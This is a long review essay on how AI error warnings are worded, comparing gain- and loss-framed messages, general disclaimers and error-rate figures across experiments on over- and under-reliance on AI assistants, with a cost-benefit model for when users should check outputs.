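Here r is the correlation and q is the share of all users who check. If half of users check overall, a correlation of 0.039 means about 52% check after the loss-framed warning and 48% after the gain-framed one. The confidence interval for this gap runs from 0.7 to 7.2 percentage points. If only one user in ten checks, the expected gap shrinks to 2.3 points. The conversion is approximate because many of the health studies measured attitudes or intentions rather than what people did.

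Even such a small difference can matter. In a company whose staff accept a million AI answers a year, four extra checks per hundred answers would mean 40,000 more checks. But most experiments are too small to detect this difference. Researchers would need about 2,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it when half of users check.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because checking a draft before sending it both detects errors and prevents harm. O'Keefe and Jensen left out screening that does both, such as colonoscopies and Pap tests, because it doesn't fit clearly into either detection or prevention. If checking works more like prevention, the 2012 meta-analysis suggests that about 54% of users would check after a gain-framed warning and 46% after a loss-framed one.

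People also go for screening about once a year, while an office worker may decide 50 times a day whether to check an AI answer. The health studies mostly measured effects soon after people read a message, so they offer little guidance on how the frames compare after weeks of use.

### Requests to take over the wheel

Experiments with automated systems have found larger differences. In *How Messages Should Be Delivered in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues put 78 people in a driving simulator whose automated system sometimes asked them to take control. Each participant's messages named either gains or losses, and described them as either close or distant in time.

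Drivers who received loss-framed messages perceived more danger, were less distracted and responded faster to the requests. Those who received gain-framed ones perceived more benefit and scored higher on compliance and intention to act. Whether the consequences were close or distant made no significant difference by itself, but it changed how the frame affected perceived risk and distraction.

Drivers' stated intentions favored the gain frame, but they responded faster to the loss frame, so a designer who measured only one of these would have chosen a frame on that basis alone. Response time matters more when a car is about to reach roadworks that it can't handle. Willingness to comply may matter more for a task without time pressure, such as reviewing a contract.

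The small sample calls for caution. With 39 people per frame, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.63 standard deviations, about eight times the average effect in the screening studies. Either the true effects are smaller than those Kim and colleagues measured, or framing matters far more in a car than in a clinic, which is plausible because a driver can act at once and the danger is physical.

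A takeover request also differs from a warning to check an answer. Drivers get the request when they need to take control, so those who follow it stop relying on the automation at the right moment. A warning under a chatbot's answer appears whether the answer is right or wrong, and users have to find the error themselves. Faster responses to takeover requests in a simulator therefore don't show that people would check a chatbot's answers more carefully.

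### Red bars on false news

In *Reliability Matters*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested positive and negative wording in warnings from an AI system. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 COVID-19 headlines, half of them false, on a seven-point scale. Under each false headline, a label stated that an AI system disputed the story. In the second experiment, 390 people saw only the label. Another 309 also saw blue bars showing how credible the system rated the content, the source and the readers' comments. The remaining 315 saw red bars instead, showing how false the system rated them.

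| | Label only | Blue bars (credible) | Red bars (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy of false headlines | 3.17 | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| Rated accuracy of true headlines | 5.48 | 5.41 | 5.33 |
| Trust in the AI system | 5.49 | 4.98 | 5.18 |

People who saw red bars believed the false headlines less than people who saw blue bars. Seo and colleagues suggest that negative information carries more weight when people are deciding whether to reject something. This could also apply to users checking an answer, since they are looking for reasons to reject it.

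The bars are closer to attribute framing than to goal framing, because they describe the news story and don't name a consequence of believing it. The two versions also weren't equivalent, because the researchers used the same scores for both. A story that scored 2 out of 5 for credibility in one version scored 2 out of 5 for falsity in the other, when the equivalent falsity score would have been 4. The red falsity bars therefore gave readers less reason to disbelieve the story, but they still lowered belief more, perhaps because of the word "false" or the colour.

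It is also unclear whether the red bars made people better at telling true stories from false ones. Ratings of true headlines fell slightly as well, though not significantly (p = 0.066), and the bars' effects on true and false headlines did not differ significantly. The AI system labelled every false headline and no true ones, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would follow a mistaken label. A third experiment, with 968 people, found no overall difference in accuracy ratings between the three versions.

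Both kinds of bars lowered trust compared with the label alone, but people who saw red bars acted more in line with the system's verdict on false stories. Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions like this when a warning gives people reasons to judge for themselves.

### A student thesis on biased answers

The most direct test of gain- and loss-framed warnings about AI output is Dao's (2025) master's thesis from Hasselt University in Belgium, *Understanding and improving student recognition of AI bias in educational contexts*. Dao showed 270 people a screenshot in which a student asks ChatGPT for help with an essay on great world leaders. The answer names George Washington, Winston Churchill, Abraham Lincoln, Steve Jobs, Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

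Each participant also saw one of four warnings about AI bias, which combined a gain or a loss with consequences now or in the future. A gain-framed version promised more accurate and fair responses to those who spot bias. Its loss-framed counterpart warned that people who don't check might "unknowingly rely on incorrect or unfair information". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the tool was biased in three ways:

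| Type of bias | Loss-framed | Gain-framed | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.95 | 4.20 | below 0.001 |
| Race | 4.98 | 4.42 | 0.002 |
| Profession | 4.82 | 4.43 | 0.025 |

The differences are about a quarter to half of a standard deviation, several times the average effect in the screening studies. Dao concludes that loss-framed warnings help students detect bias and recommends using them, preferably with immediate consequences. The evidence for that combination is weak, since no interaction between frame and timing was significant at the 5% level.

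Higher ratings don't necessarily mean better detection. Suppose students would normally call 60 of 100 biased answers biased, and 20 of 100 fair ones. If a warning raises these figures to 75 and 35, students catch 15 more biased answers but also wrongly call 15 more fair ones biased. The thesis discusses this problem and cites earlier research in which warnings helped people spot deception but sometimes also increased false alarms. However, its experiment included only a biased answer, so the results can't distinguish better judgement from general suspicion.

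No group saw the answer without a warning, so it is unclear whether the loss-framed messages made people more alert or the gain-framed ones reassured them. Readers may also have taken the phrase "incorrect or unfair information" as a hint about what they were supposed to find. The thesis supports the view that loss wording makes people rate an answer more critically on a questionnaire. A stronger test would include fair answers and let participants rewrite the essay.

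### When readers resent the pressure

People who feel that a message threatens their freedom to choose may resist it, a response that psychologists call reactance. *Self-image matters* describes three online experiments with advertisements for healthy eating, in which loss-framed messages provoked more reactance than gain-framed ones. People who felt reactance liked the advertisements less and were less willing to engage with the advertiser. The effect was stronger among people who worry more about how others see them and among people less motivated by hopes and ambitions.

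The company that warns users about an AI assistant often also sells it, and users irritated by a warning may ignore it, turn it off or think less of the product. Someone who has drafted contracts for 20 years may not welcome being told they will lose clients if they fail to check a clause. Reactance may also help explain why drivers in the simulator scored lower on compliance under the loss frame, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

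Who bears the loss may also matter. Most research on health framing concerns readers' own health, but an error by a lawyer's or a nurse's AI assistant may harm a client or patient. Organ donation is a closer comparison. *Effect of persuasive messages on National Health Service Organ Donor Registrations* cites an American study by Reinhart and others in which students responded better to gain-framed appeals to donate. This is a reason not to assume that loss frames work equally well when the patient bears the risk, though a single study of donation can't settle how nurses will react to AI warnings.

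### When fear leads people to stop using the system

Health campaigners have long disagreed about whether frightening messages persuade people or drive them away. AI warnings have an additional problem, because users can avoid the threatened loss without taking the recommended action. A user who reads "If you don't check this translation, you may offend a customer" may check the translation or may decide not to use the translator.

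Giving up the system can be right if checking its output takes longer than doing the work by hand. Otherwise it is under-reliance. A test that counts only the errors users accept can't detect under-reliance, because a warning that made everyone stop using the system would get a perfect score.

Users have less reason to abandon a system when they can check its output quickly. For example, a warning that a contract summary may have left out an exception is more useful beside a link to the relevant clause. Without the link, readers mostly learn that they are at risk and will have to read all 40 pages of the contract.

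### When the loss is too vague to act on

One of the loss-framed messages in Dao's thesis warned students that they "might face challenges" in a future shaped by AI, which gave them little idea of what could go wrong or what to do about it. Even the message about immediate consequences didn't explain how to look for bias. A warning such as "Check whether the list includes any women, or you may hand in a one-sided essay" would point to the fault in the answer about world leaders.

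Describing a loss vaguely also makes it hard for users to decide whether checking is worth the time. A bookkeeper who reads "If you don't check, you may lose money" doesn't know whether the sum is $5 or $5,000. "If you don't compare the due dates with the invoices, you may pay late fees" names an action and a loss that the bookkeeper can estimate.

Specific warnings can also lead users to overlook other errors. A bookkeeper who has been told to compare due dates may stop looking at the amounts, so the writer needs to know which errors the system makes most often and which do the most harm. If the errors are too varied to name, a specific warning will direct many users' attention to the wrong place.

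## General error notices in AI assistants, and what happens once users see errors

A chatbot that answers questions about tax, cooking and software can make too many kinds of mistakes to list in a one-line warning, so companies usually show every user the same general error notice. Experiments with such notices have produced mixed results. People also judge an assistant by the mistakes they have seen it make, and that experience can reinforce or outweigh the notice.

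### What current notices contain

Google's Gemini has a footnote similar to ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes it as "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." Another version, used as the title of the blog post *Gemini Is AI and Can Make Mistakes*, doesn't ask users to check anything.

The companies' help pages contain more detail than the short notices in the chat, but users have to look for them. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical errors, such as invented quotations and citations, and says that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* advises users not to treat Claude as their only source of truth and to "carefully scrutinize any high-stakes advice". Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* says that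 Gemini "will make mistakes".

None of these texts gives an error rate. "Can make mistakes" is true of a system that errs once in a million answers and of one that errs in every second answer. Google's "will" presents errors as certain but doesn't indicate how often they occur. Anthropic comes closest to a rate by writing that Claude "can occasionally" be wrong. The short notices name neither a consequence of failing to check nor a benefit of checking, though Anthropic's help page says that reading the web pages Claude cites can help users spot information that is easy to misinterpret out of context. Users also have to decide which information is important or which advice is high-stakes.

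A notice that appears with every answer cannot help users tell right answers from wrong ones:

P(notice | wrong answer) = P(notice | right answer) = 1, so P(wrong answer | notice) = P(wrong answer)

A general error notice appears under every answer, so if 20% of an assistant's answers are wrong, 20% of the answers with the notice are wrong too. The notice can still reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance if it prompts users to check answers, but it can't reduce both if it only makes users warier of every answer.

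In 2023, ChatGPT's notice warned of inaccurate information "about people, places, or facts" but included no advice to check its answers. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, called the notice clearly inadequate after a lawyer submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. This case shows that a standing notice can fail, but not how often, because news reports don't cover the users who heed it.

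Microsoft's design guideline *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* presents Gemini's notice as a way to reduce over-reliance, but users can learn little about how well a system performs from a notice without an error rate. Microsoft adds that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with actual users.

Companies may also post notices to limit their legal liability, but the protection seems limited, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advisers that organisations provide to customers, patients or staff. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the airline's website.

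### The same warning in two experiments

Vicente and Matute tested a general warning in their second and third experiments, using the simulated diagnosis task from the first. This time they recruited participants through the online platform Prolific, and the AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. The warned groups also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. The message appeared once, on a separate screen before the task.

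The second experiment had 198 participants, all of whom worked with the AI for 60 samples and then without it for 25. The third had 243, including a group that read the warning but worked alone throughout:

| | Warned, with AI | Not warned, with AI | Warned, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Wrong on misleading samples, AI on | 17% | 30% | – |
| Wrong on the same type, AI off | 14% | 28% | – |
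| Wrong on 40% dark samples, correct AI advice | 6% | 6% | – |
| **Third experiment** | | | |
| Wrong on misleading samples, AI on | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Wrong on the same type, AI off | 15% | 24% | 6% |
| Wrong on 40% dark samples, correct AI advice | 5% | 3% | 13% |

In the second experiment, the warning significantly reduced errors on the misleading samples over the whole task (p = 0.005). In the third, the AI's bad advice raised the error rate from 4% to 35% among people without a warning, and the warning reduced that 31-point increase by only about 3 points.

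In the third experiment, the AI was always right on samples with 40% dark cells, and people working alone made more mistakes on these samples than people with its help. The warned group kept most of that benefit, so there is little sign that the warning caused under-reliance.

While the AI was on, the warning reduced errors by about 13 percentage points in one experiment and 3 in the other, but chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, overlap widely, at roughly 3 to 22 points for the larger effect and −9 to 15 for the smaller one. Weighting each experiment by its precision gives a combined estimate of about 9 points (1 to 16).

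If the difference is real, the new instructions in the third experiment may be responsible. Vicente and Matute added an explanation of what would happen when the AI was "on" or "off", and a message at the start of each phase showing which it was. People may therefore have begun the task thinking about the AI's help rather than its mistakes. This would fit the results, since the unwarned groups performed similarly in the two experiments (30% and 35%) while the warned groups did not (17% and 32%). But every group that saw the warning in the third experiment also saw the new messages, so this explanation is untested.

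The results are more consistent for the period after the AI was turned off. Warned participants repeated its mistake less often in both experiments, by 14 and 9 points, and the combined estimate is about 12 points (5 to 18). The third experiment alone doesn't establish the effect, because the direct test of the warning is the comparison between warned and unwarned participants, and they did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute point out that unwarned participants still made more errors than people who had always worked alone (p = 0.001), while warned participants did not differ significantly from those people (p = 0.485).

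People can follow a recommendation without adopting the rule behind it. A warned participant may have followed the label above a sample because contradicting it felt risky, then gone back to counting dark cells when the label disappeared. The warning didn't clearly protect participants in new cases. In the second experiment, warned participants classified 59% of the evenly mixed samples in line with the AI's mistake, while unwarned participants did so for 66%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.276).

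People followed the bad advice even though they knew roughly how often the AI was wrong. In the third experiment, more than 80% of each AI group reported noticing errors. On average, the warned group estimated the AI's error rate at 20% and the unwarned group at 19%, close to the true rate of 17%.

### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three ambiguous cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could then change their answer. Half of the students saw the notice displayed prominently.

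Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The estimate is so imprecise that the notice could have cut the odds of changing by about half or more than doubled them. Students also relied little on ChatGPT to begin with, giving its advice about half the weight that people typically give to advice in similar experiments, so the notice had little reliance to reduce. The researchers had made every case fit both diagnoses, so it is unclear whether switching was over-reliance or the right response.

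Students who kept their diagnosis explained their disagreement somewhat more often if they had seen the notice (60% against 51%, p = 0.059). If that difference is real, the notice may have prompted some students to think harder without changing their decisions.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured over-reliance and under-reliance separately. They asked 400 online participants to answer two logic questions from the LSAT (the American law school admission test) and to estimate the contents of two jars from photographs. Participants answered each question, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information" because the model might not know the user's full situation.

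Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: switched to correct advice | 66% | 71% | 0.2 |
| LSAT: switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 0.05 |
| Jars: adopted a helpful number almost fully | 47% | 39% | 0.2 |
| Jars: adopted an unhelpful number almost fully | 32% | 21% | 0.02 |

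Bo and colleagues combined the two kinds of mistake by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often. On the LSAT, the ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04), and they conclude that the disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The evidence for less under-reliance is weak, since the rise in following good advice, from 66% to 71%, could easily be chance.

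In the jar task, the disclaimer made people less likely to adopt bad numbers, and may have done the same for good ones. The ratio did not improve significantly. Under looser definitions of reliance, which count people who moved only partway towards the advice, neither rate changed significantly. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve the accuracy of final answers in either task.

The LSAT result is hard to explain, because the same disclaimer followed both good and bad advice. It could have helped people tell the two apart only by making them examine the argument more closely. Yet people who saw it spent about as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who didn't. Bo and colleagues also compared three treatments on several measures, so one result with a p value of 0.04 may be due to chance.

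The other two treatments required more effort from users. One highlighted words that the model had generated with low confidence, and the other removed the final answer so that users had to work it out from the explanation. On the LSAT, both cut the rate of switching to wrong advice to below 40%. They also reduced switching to correct advice, but not significantly. Making advice harder to use seems to reduce reliance on both correct and wrong advice.

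These participants had more chance to notice a mistake than many chatbot users do, because they had already worked on each question themselves. A user who asks for an answer straight away has no answer of their own to compare it with. The disclaimer might help such a user less, or it might help them more if nothing else makes them stop and think.

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it and relying on it. A warning may change one without changing the others. In a 2025 study by Spearing and others, for example, information about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims it had generated.

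Telling users where an AI system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and others in which people detected more errors in three kinds of task after reading such descriptions. These descriptions can help users decide what to check because, unlike a general notice, they apply to only some answers.

Convincing AI errors can mislead people even after long training. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberately planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. But since 20 hours of teaching did not stop the errors from lowering scores, a one-line notice is unlikely to do so.

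### Do users stop noticing a standing notice?

People tend to ignore alarms that are usually false, which is known as alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues expect static disclaimers to have the same problem and suggest that such disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, someone who follows the notice and checks every answer will find nothing wrong in 19 checks out of 20. Following the notice seems less worthwhile as the assistant becomes more accurate.

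This prediction is reasonable, but the experiments on AI notices barely test it. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer only four times. Vicente and Matute's saw their warning once, so they could forget it but could not get used to seeing it. In their third experiment, a task of about 13 minutes, both the warned and unwarned groups made more errors on the misleading samples in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first. In their second experiment, the warning's effect did not change significantly over time.

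Field studies of how people respond to false information from organisations' AI advisers are also rare, according to Blanchard and colleagues. They label only one of the 18 studies in their table a field experiment. It tested training in how to write prompts, not a warning, with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group.

None of the 18 compares gain-framed with loss-framed warnings, and no field experiment elsewhere seems to either. Any claim that one frame keeps working better in daily use is therefore a guess based on short experiments. A loss-framed warning might hold people's attention longer because it mentions something they care about, or they might start ignoring it sooner because the threatened loss almost never happens.

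### Paying for a tool that makes mistakes

Users also learn about errors by seeing them. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. People judge an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser for mistakes, even minor ones. The idea predates chatbots, and later research has often found that people instead follow automated advice too readily.

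*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 American adults responded to errors by an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. They then stated the most they would pay to use it on a new diagram, knowing they would receive 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and participants whose bid was at least that high bought the chance at the random price. This gave them no reason to bid more or less than the chance was worth to them.

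Suppose participants expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration. Someone who cared only about average earnings would bid 50 cents times the chance of success. Prospect theory predicts a different bid, b, which makes the possible gain and the possible loss cancel out:

w⁺(p) × (50 − b)^0.88 = 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p) × b^0.88

Here p is the chance of success, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, the predictions compare with the actual bids as follows:

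| Errors seen | Average bid | Bid based on average earnings | Bid predicted by prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents | 33 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents | 20 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents | 13 cents |

Seeing more errors significantly reduced people's bids, but by much less than either calculation predicts. Both calculations predict a drop of 20 cents between one error and five, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People bid less than the tool's average earnings when it was usually right, and close to that average when it was wrong half the time.

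The calculations leave out some features of the experiment. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, which took effort and could have produced better or worse results than the demonstrations. They also saw a summary of the tool's performance before bidding, so the effect doesn't come from watching errors alone. Since everyone saw at least one error, the experiment can't show whether the first one accounts for most of the effect, as algorithm aversion might suggest. It does show that people who saw the tool fail half the time were still willing to pay for it.

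Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at something easy seems less predictable. But average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.161). In a questionnaire, however, easy errors significantly affected how useful participants expected AI to be. Errors on easy tasks may therefore damage a system's reputation more than they reduce its use.

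### When users never learn that an answer was wrong

People can adjust to errors only if they find out about them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The instructions included the sentence "The advisor may not always be correct", followed by a request to think critically. The experiments show how much over-reliance can remain after people read such a notice, but they don't test the notice's effect, because everyone in these conversations read it.

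In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the assistant was either right or wrong about all of the first four questions. Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each one. The assistant then argued for a wrong answer to a fifth question, which participants had originally answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Other participants saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer. The table gives the share of people who abandoned their correct answer to the fifth question:

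| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When people got feedback, they learned to distrust an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, the assistant's record had no significant effect, and an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded almost half of the people. In an earlier experiment in the series, which also gave no feedback, people rated the always-wrong assistant as less accurate than the always-right one. They still followed the always-wrong assistant about as often on the last question (89% against 90%), although they had felt unsure about these questions.

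An assistant's good record can leave users poorly protected against its first error. Among people who received feedback, two-thirds of those who had seen four right answers gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Their reliance was reasonable, given what they had seen. The more accurate an assistant is, the more often its users will see such a run of right answers, and the less practice they will have at catching mistakes.

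How much users learn about an assistant's errors from experience depends on their task. A programmer often finds out within seconds that code doesn't run, whereas someone who asks for the date of a battle may never discover that the answer was wrong. Suppose an assistant makes 10 mistakes in 100 answers and a user notices 2 of them. To that user, the error rate looks like 2%. A general notice that the assistant "can make mistakes" can't correct that impression because it is true at either rate, but a notice that states the actual rate could.

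Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. People followed the AI more often overall (83% against 65%), which does not fit a general aversion to algorithms. But a record that was half wrong, rather than perfect, reduced the AI's influence more than it reduced a human's, as algorithm aversion would predict. People may start with more faith in an AI and also lose more of it when they learn that the AI was wrong.

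### When a company presents its AI as highly competent

Companies influence users' starting expectations through advertising and training as well as notices. The University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment by Sanjukta Das Smith, Laura Amo and Victoria Gonzalez in which more than 300 working adults read workplace scenarios where they relied on an AI system for decisions. Some descriptions of the system were neutral, and others stressed its competence. Participants then learned that the system had made no errors, minor errors or major ones.

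Participants forgave small mistakes more readily when the system's description had stressed its competence. After a major mistake, trust fell sharply regardless of how the researchers had described the system. According to the paper's abstract, in *Building Trust in AI* (2025), a strong portrayal of the system's abilities also increased both trust and planned action. Participants were responding to imagined situations, so their answers are better evidence of attitudes than of reliance.

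If people use their expectations of a system as a reference point, praising it beforehand should make any error feel like a larger loss, even a small one. Users' forgiveness of small errors is easier to explain by what they already believe about the system. Someone who thinks a system is excellent can dismiss a misplaced comma in a report as a slip, but would find it hard to keep that belief if the report got the company's profits wrong by half.

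That forgiveness may be useful when a system is as good as its reputation, because it keeps people from giving up a good tool over a trivial fault, but it is dangerous when small errors are early signs of larger ones. An accountant who overlooks a few rounding errors because the software is supposed to be excellent may miss the first sign that it is reading the wrong column.

Praise for a system can also weaken its error notice. Blanchard and colleagues point out that organisations that post disclaimers usually market the system too, and that describing a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages users to treat its output as checked. A bank might introduce an assistant to its staff as "expert support you can count on" and put "can make mistakes" in small grey type under the text box. A test of the notice alone would miss most of what the bank has led its staff to expect.

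## Choosing the wording for a particular system

A warning that suits a hospital's medication lookup may do harm on a tool that drafts office emails, or vice versa. Before choosing between an accuracy figure and an error figure, a writer needs to know whether people rely on the system too much or too little, and whether checking its output is worth their time.

### Too much reliance or too little?

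Many groups of users rely on AI too little in some cases and too much in others. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answering science questions with an AI assistant had an under-reliance rate of about 41% and an over-reliance rate of about 35%. A warning that made them doubt every answer would probably have reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study with a similar result, in which people given hedged AI answers felt less confident and accepted fewer answers, but were no more accurate.

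When a system is much better than its users, lowering their reliance on it can worsen their results even if they over-rely. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working alone solved 24.6% of visual puzzles, while those who saw an AI system's predictions solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Participants agreed with correct predictions far more often than they recovered from incorrect ones, so they were over-relying on the system. But a warning that made everyone work as if they were alone would have more than halved their scores.

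In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let people delegate decisions to AI systems chosen from a pool of ten, some of them poor. Participants who knew nothing about each system's quality used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. Another group saw full quality information, so an error figure would hardly have helped them. They avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than they could have by always delegating.

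A company can find out whether its users rely on the system too much or too little by comparing how often they follow its right and wrong answers. Chat logs alone won't show this, because they record what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026). A user who thanks the assistant may then check every figure or paste the whole answer into a report unchecked.

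### When checking pays

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost of an error that nobody catches and C the cost of a check. If the check catches every error and corrections are free, checking costs C and accepting the answer costs p × L on average, so checking pays when:

p > C / L

Weather forecasters use the same rule. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. It is worth taking when the chance of bad weather exceeds 10%. Unlike the accept-or-check model, which predicts what users will do, this rule shows what would serve them best on average.

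Real checks miss errors, and corrections take time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who detects only some of the AI's errors and has to redo the task after finding one. If a check catches a share s of errors and each correction costs F, checking pays when:

p > C / [s × (L − F)]

The following made-up figures show how the rule applies to the two systems. The hospital counts the average harm from a wrong dose as equal to 1,000 minutes of staff time, because most wrong doses do little damage and a few do a great deal.

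| | Email drafting aid | Medication lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error | 10% | 1% |
| Cost of a check | 2 min | 1 min |
| Cost of an uncaught error | 5 min | 1,000 min |
| Error rate above which checking pays | 40% | 0.1% |
| Average result of one check | 1.5 min lost | 9 min saved |

The dose lookup makes a tenth as many errors as the email drafting aid, but only the lookup is worth checking. Users who went by the error figures alone would check the emails and accept the doses. The conclusion is the same if checks catch 80% of errors and a correction takes one minute for an email and five for a dose. The error rates above which checking is worthwhile then rise to 62.5% for emails and 0.13% for doses.

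A warning affects only the people who heed it. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, account for this by adding q, the probability that someone acts on a warning, to the weather forecasters' rule. The average cost with a warning becomes qC + (1 − q)pL, so the warning saves q × (pL − C) compared with no warning. When checking isn't worthwhile, this saving is negative, and more persuasive wording increases the loss. If a new wording leads users to check 30 more outputs in every hundred, the hospital saves 270 minutes and the office loses 45.

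These totals assume that people who heed the warning check the output, but some may stop using the system instead. If an email takes ten minutes to write by hand, rejecting a draft takes far more time than the half minute lost on average by accepting it. A nurse who distrusts the lookup and works from memory, getting 3% of doses wrong, triples the expected harm. The lookup's warning should therefore specify what to check, for example "Confirm this dose in the hospital formulary before giving it." The drafting aid does not need a warning that slows every user down.

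The answer can change when people use the same system for another task. If employees also use the drafting aid for letters to customers, and an error in such a letter takes 100 minutes to fix, a two-minute check saves time on average at any error rate above 2%. The company could show a reminder only when a draft is addressed to someone outside the company.

Writers will often have to do their own measurement of C, the cost of checking. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that most research on trust and verification concerns high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, and that the cumulative burden of checking everyday output has received less attention. Timing a dozen employees as they check real drafts would give a rough estimate of C. The harm from an error is harder to estimate, but a rough figure is enough when the error rate is far from the threshold. For the lookup, checking would still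 be worthwhile even if the hospital had overestimated the harm by a factor of nine.

### One figure or both?

Suppose an assistant for tax advisers answers 95% of questions correctly. Its notice could present that result in several ways:

| Wording | Example | When to consider it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error figure | "5% of answers are wrong." | Users over-rely and checking pays | May deter people who already use the system too little |
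| Accuracy figure | "95% of answers are right." | Users reject good answers | Readers have to work out the error rate |
| Both figures | "95% of answers are right and 5% are wrong." | Users differ, or nobody knows which way they err | Takes more space |
| Counts | "Of 100 answers, 95 are right and 5 are wrong." | Readers find percentages difficult | Little sign that it changes choices about AI |
| Figures by task | "UK income: 2 in 100 wrong. Foreign income: 32 in 100 wrong." | Errors cluster in certain tasks | Each task needs enough test questions |

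In the experiments on AI performance figures, giving a figure had clearer effects than the choice of frame. Giving the figure in both frames should therefore weaken a warning very little, though no group in those experiments read both.

The main argument for two-sided wording comes from research on how people respond to one-sided wording, much of it in medicine. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which physicians were more likely to choose surgery when they read survival rates than when they read mortality rates. In another study they cite, people thought a medical treatment was more effective when it had a "50% success rate" than when it had a "50% failure rate". Both versions use the same number, so careless reading of the figures can't explain the difference. These studies concern treatments rather than AI, and they don't show that also giving the second figure solves the problem. The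 disease-problem experiments have produced conflicting results on whether completing a description removes the framing effect.

Accuracy figures can also help people choose between systems. When Erlei and colleagues showed participants each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, people became better at avoiding poor systems without changing how much they delegated overall. A buyer comparing products needs such a figure, in either frame, while an adviser with only one assistant needs to know which of its answers to check.

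### Counts out of 100

Natural frequencies present a risk as a count of cases, such as 1 in 4, instead of a percentage. Much of the argument for them comes from medical tests, where patients and doctors must combine several rates. Suppose software that reads scans detects 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 9% of healthy patients, and 1% of patients have a tumour. Those percentages make a flag look reliable. In counts, 10 of 1,000 patients have a tumour. The software flags 9 of them and 89 of the 990 healthy patients, so only 9 of the 98 flags are right.

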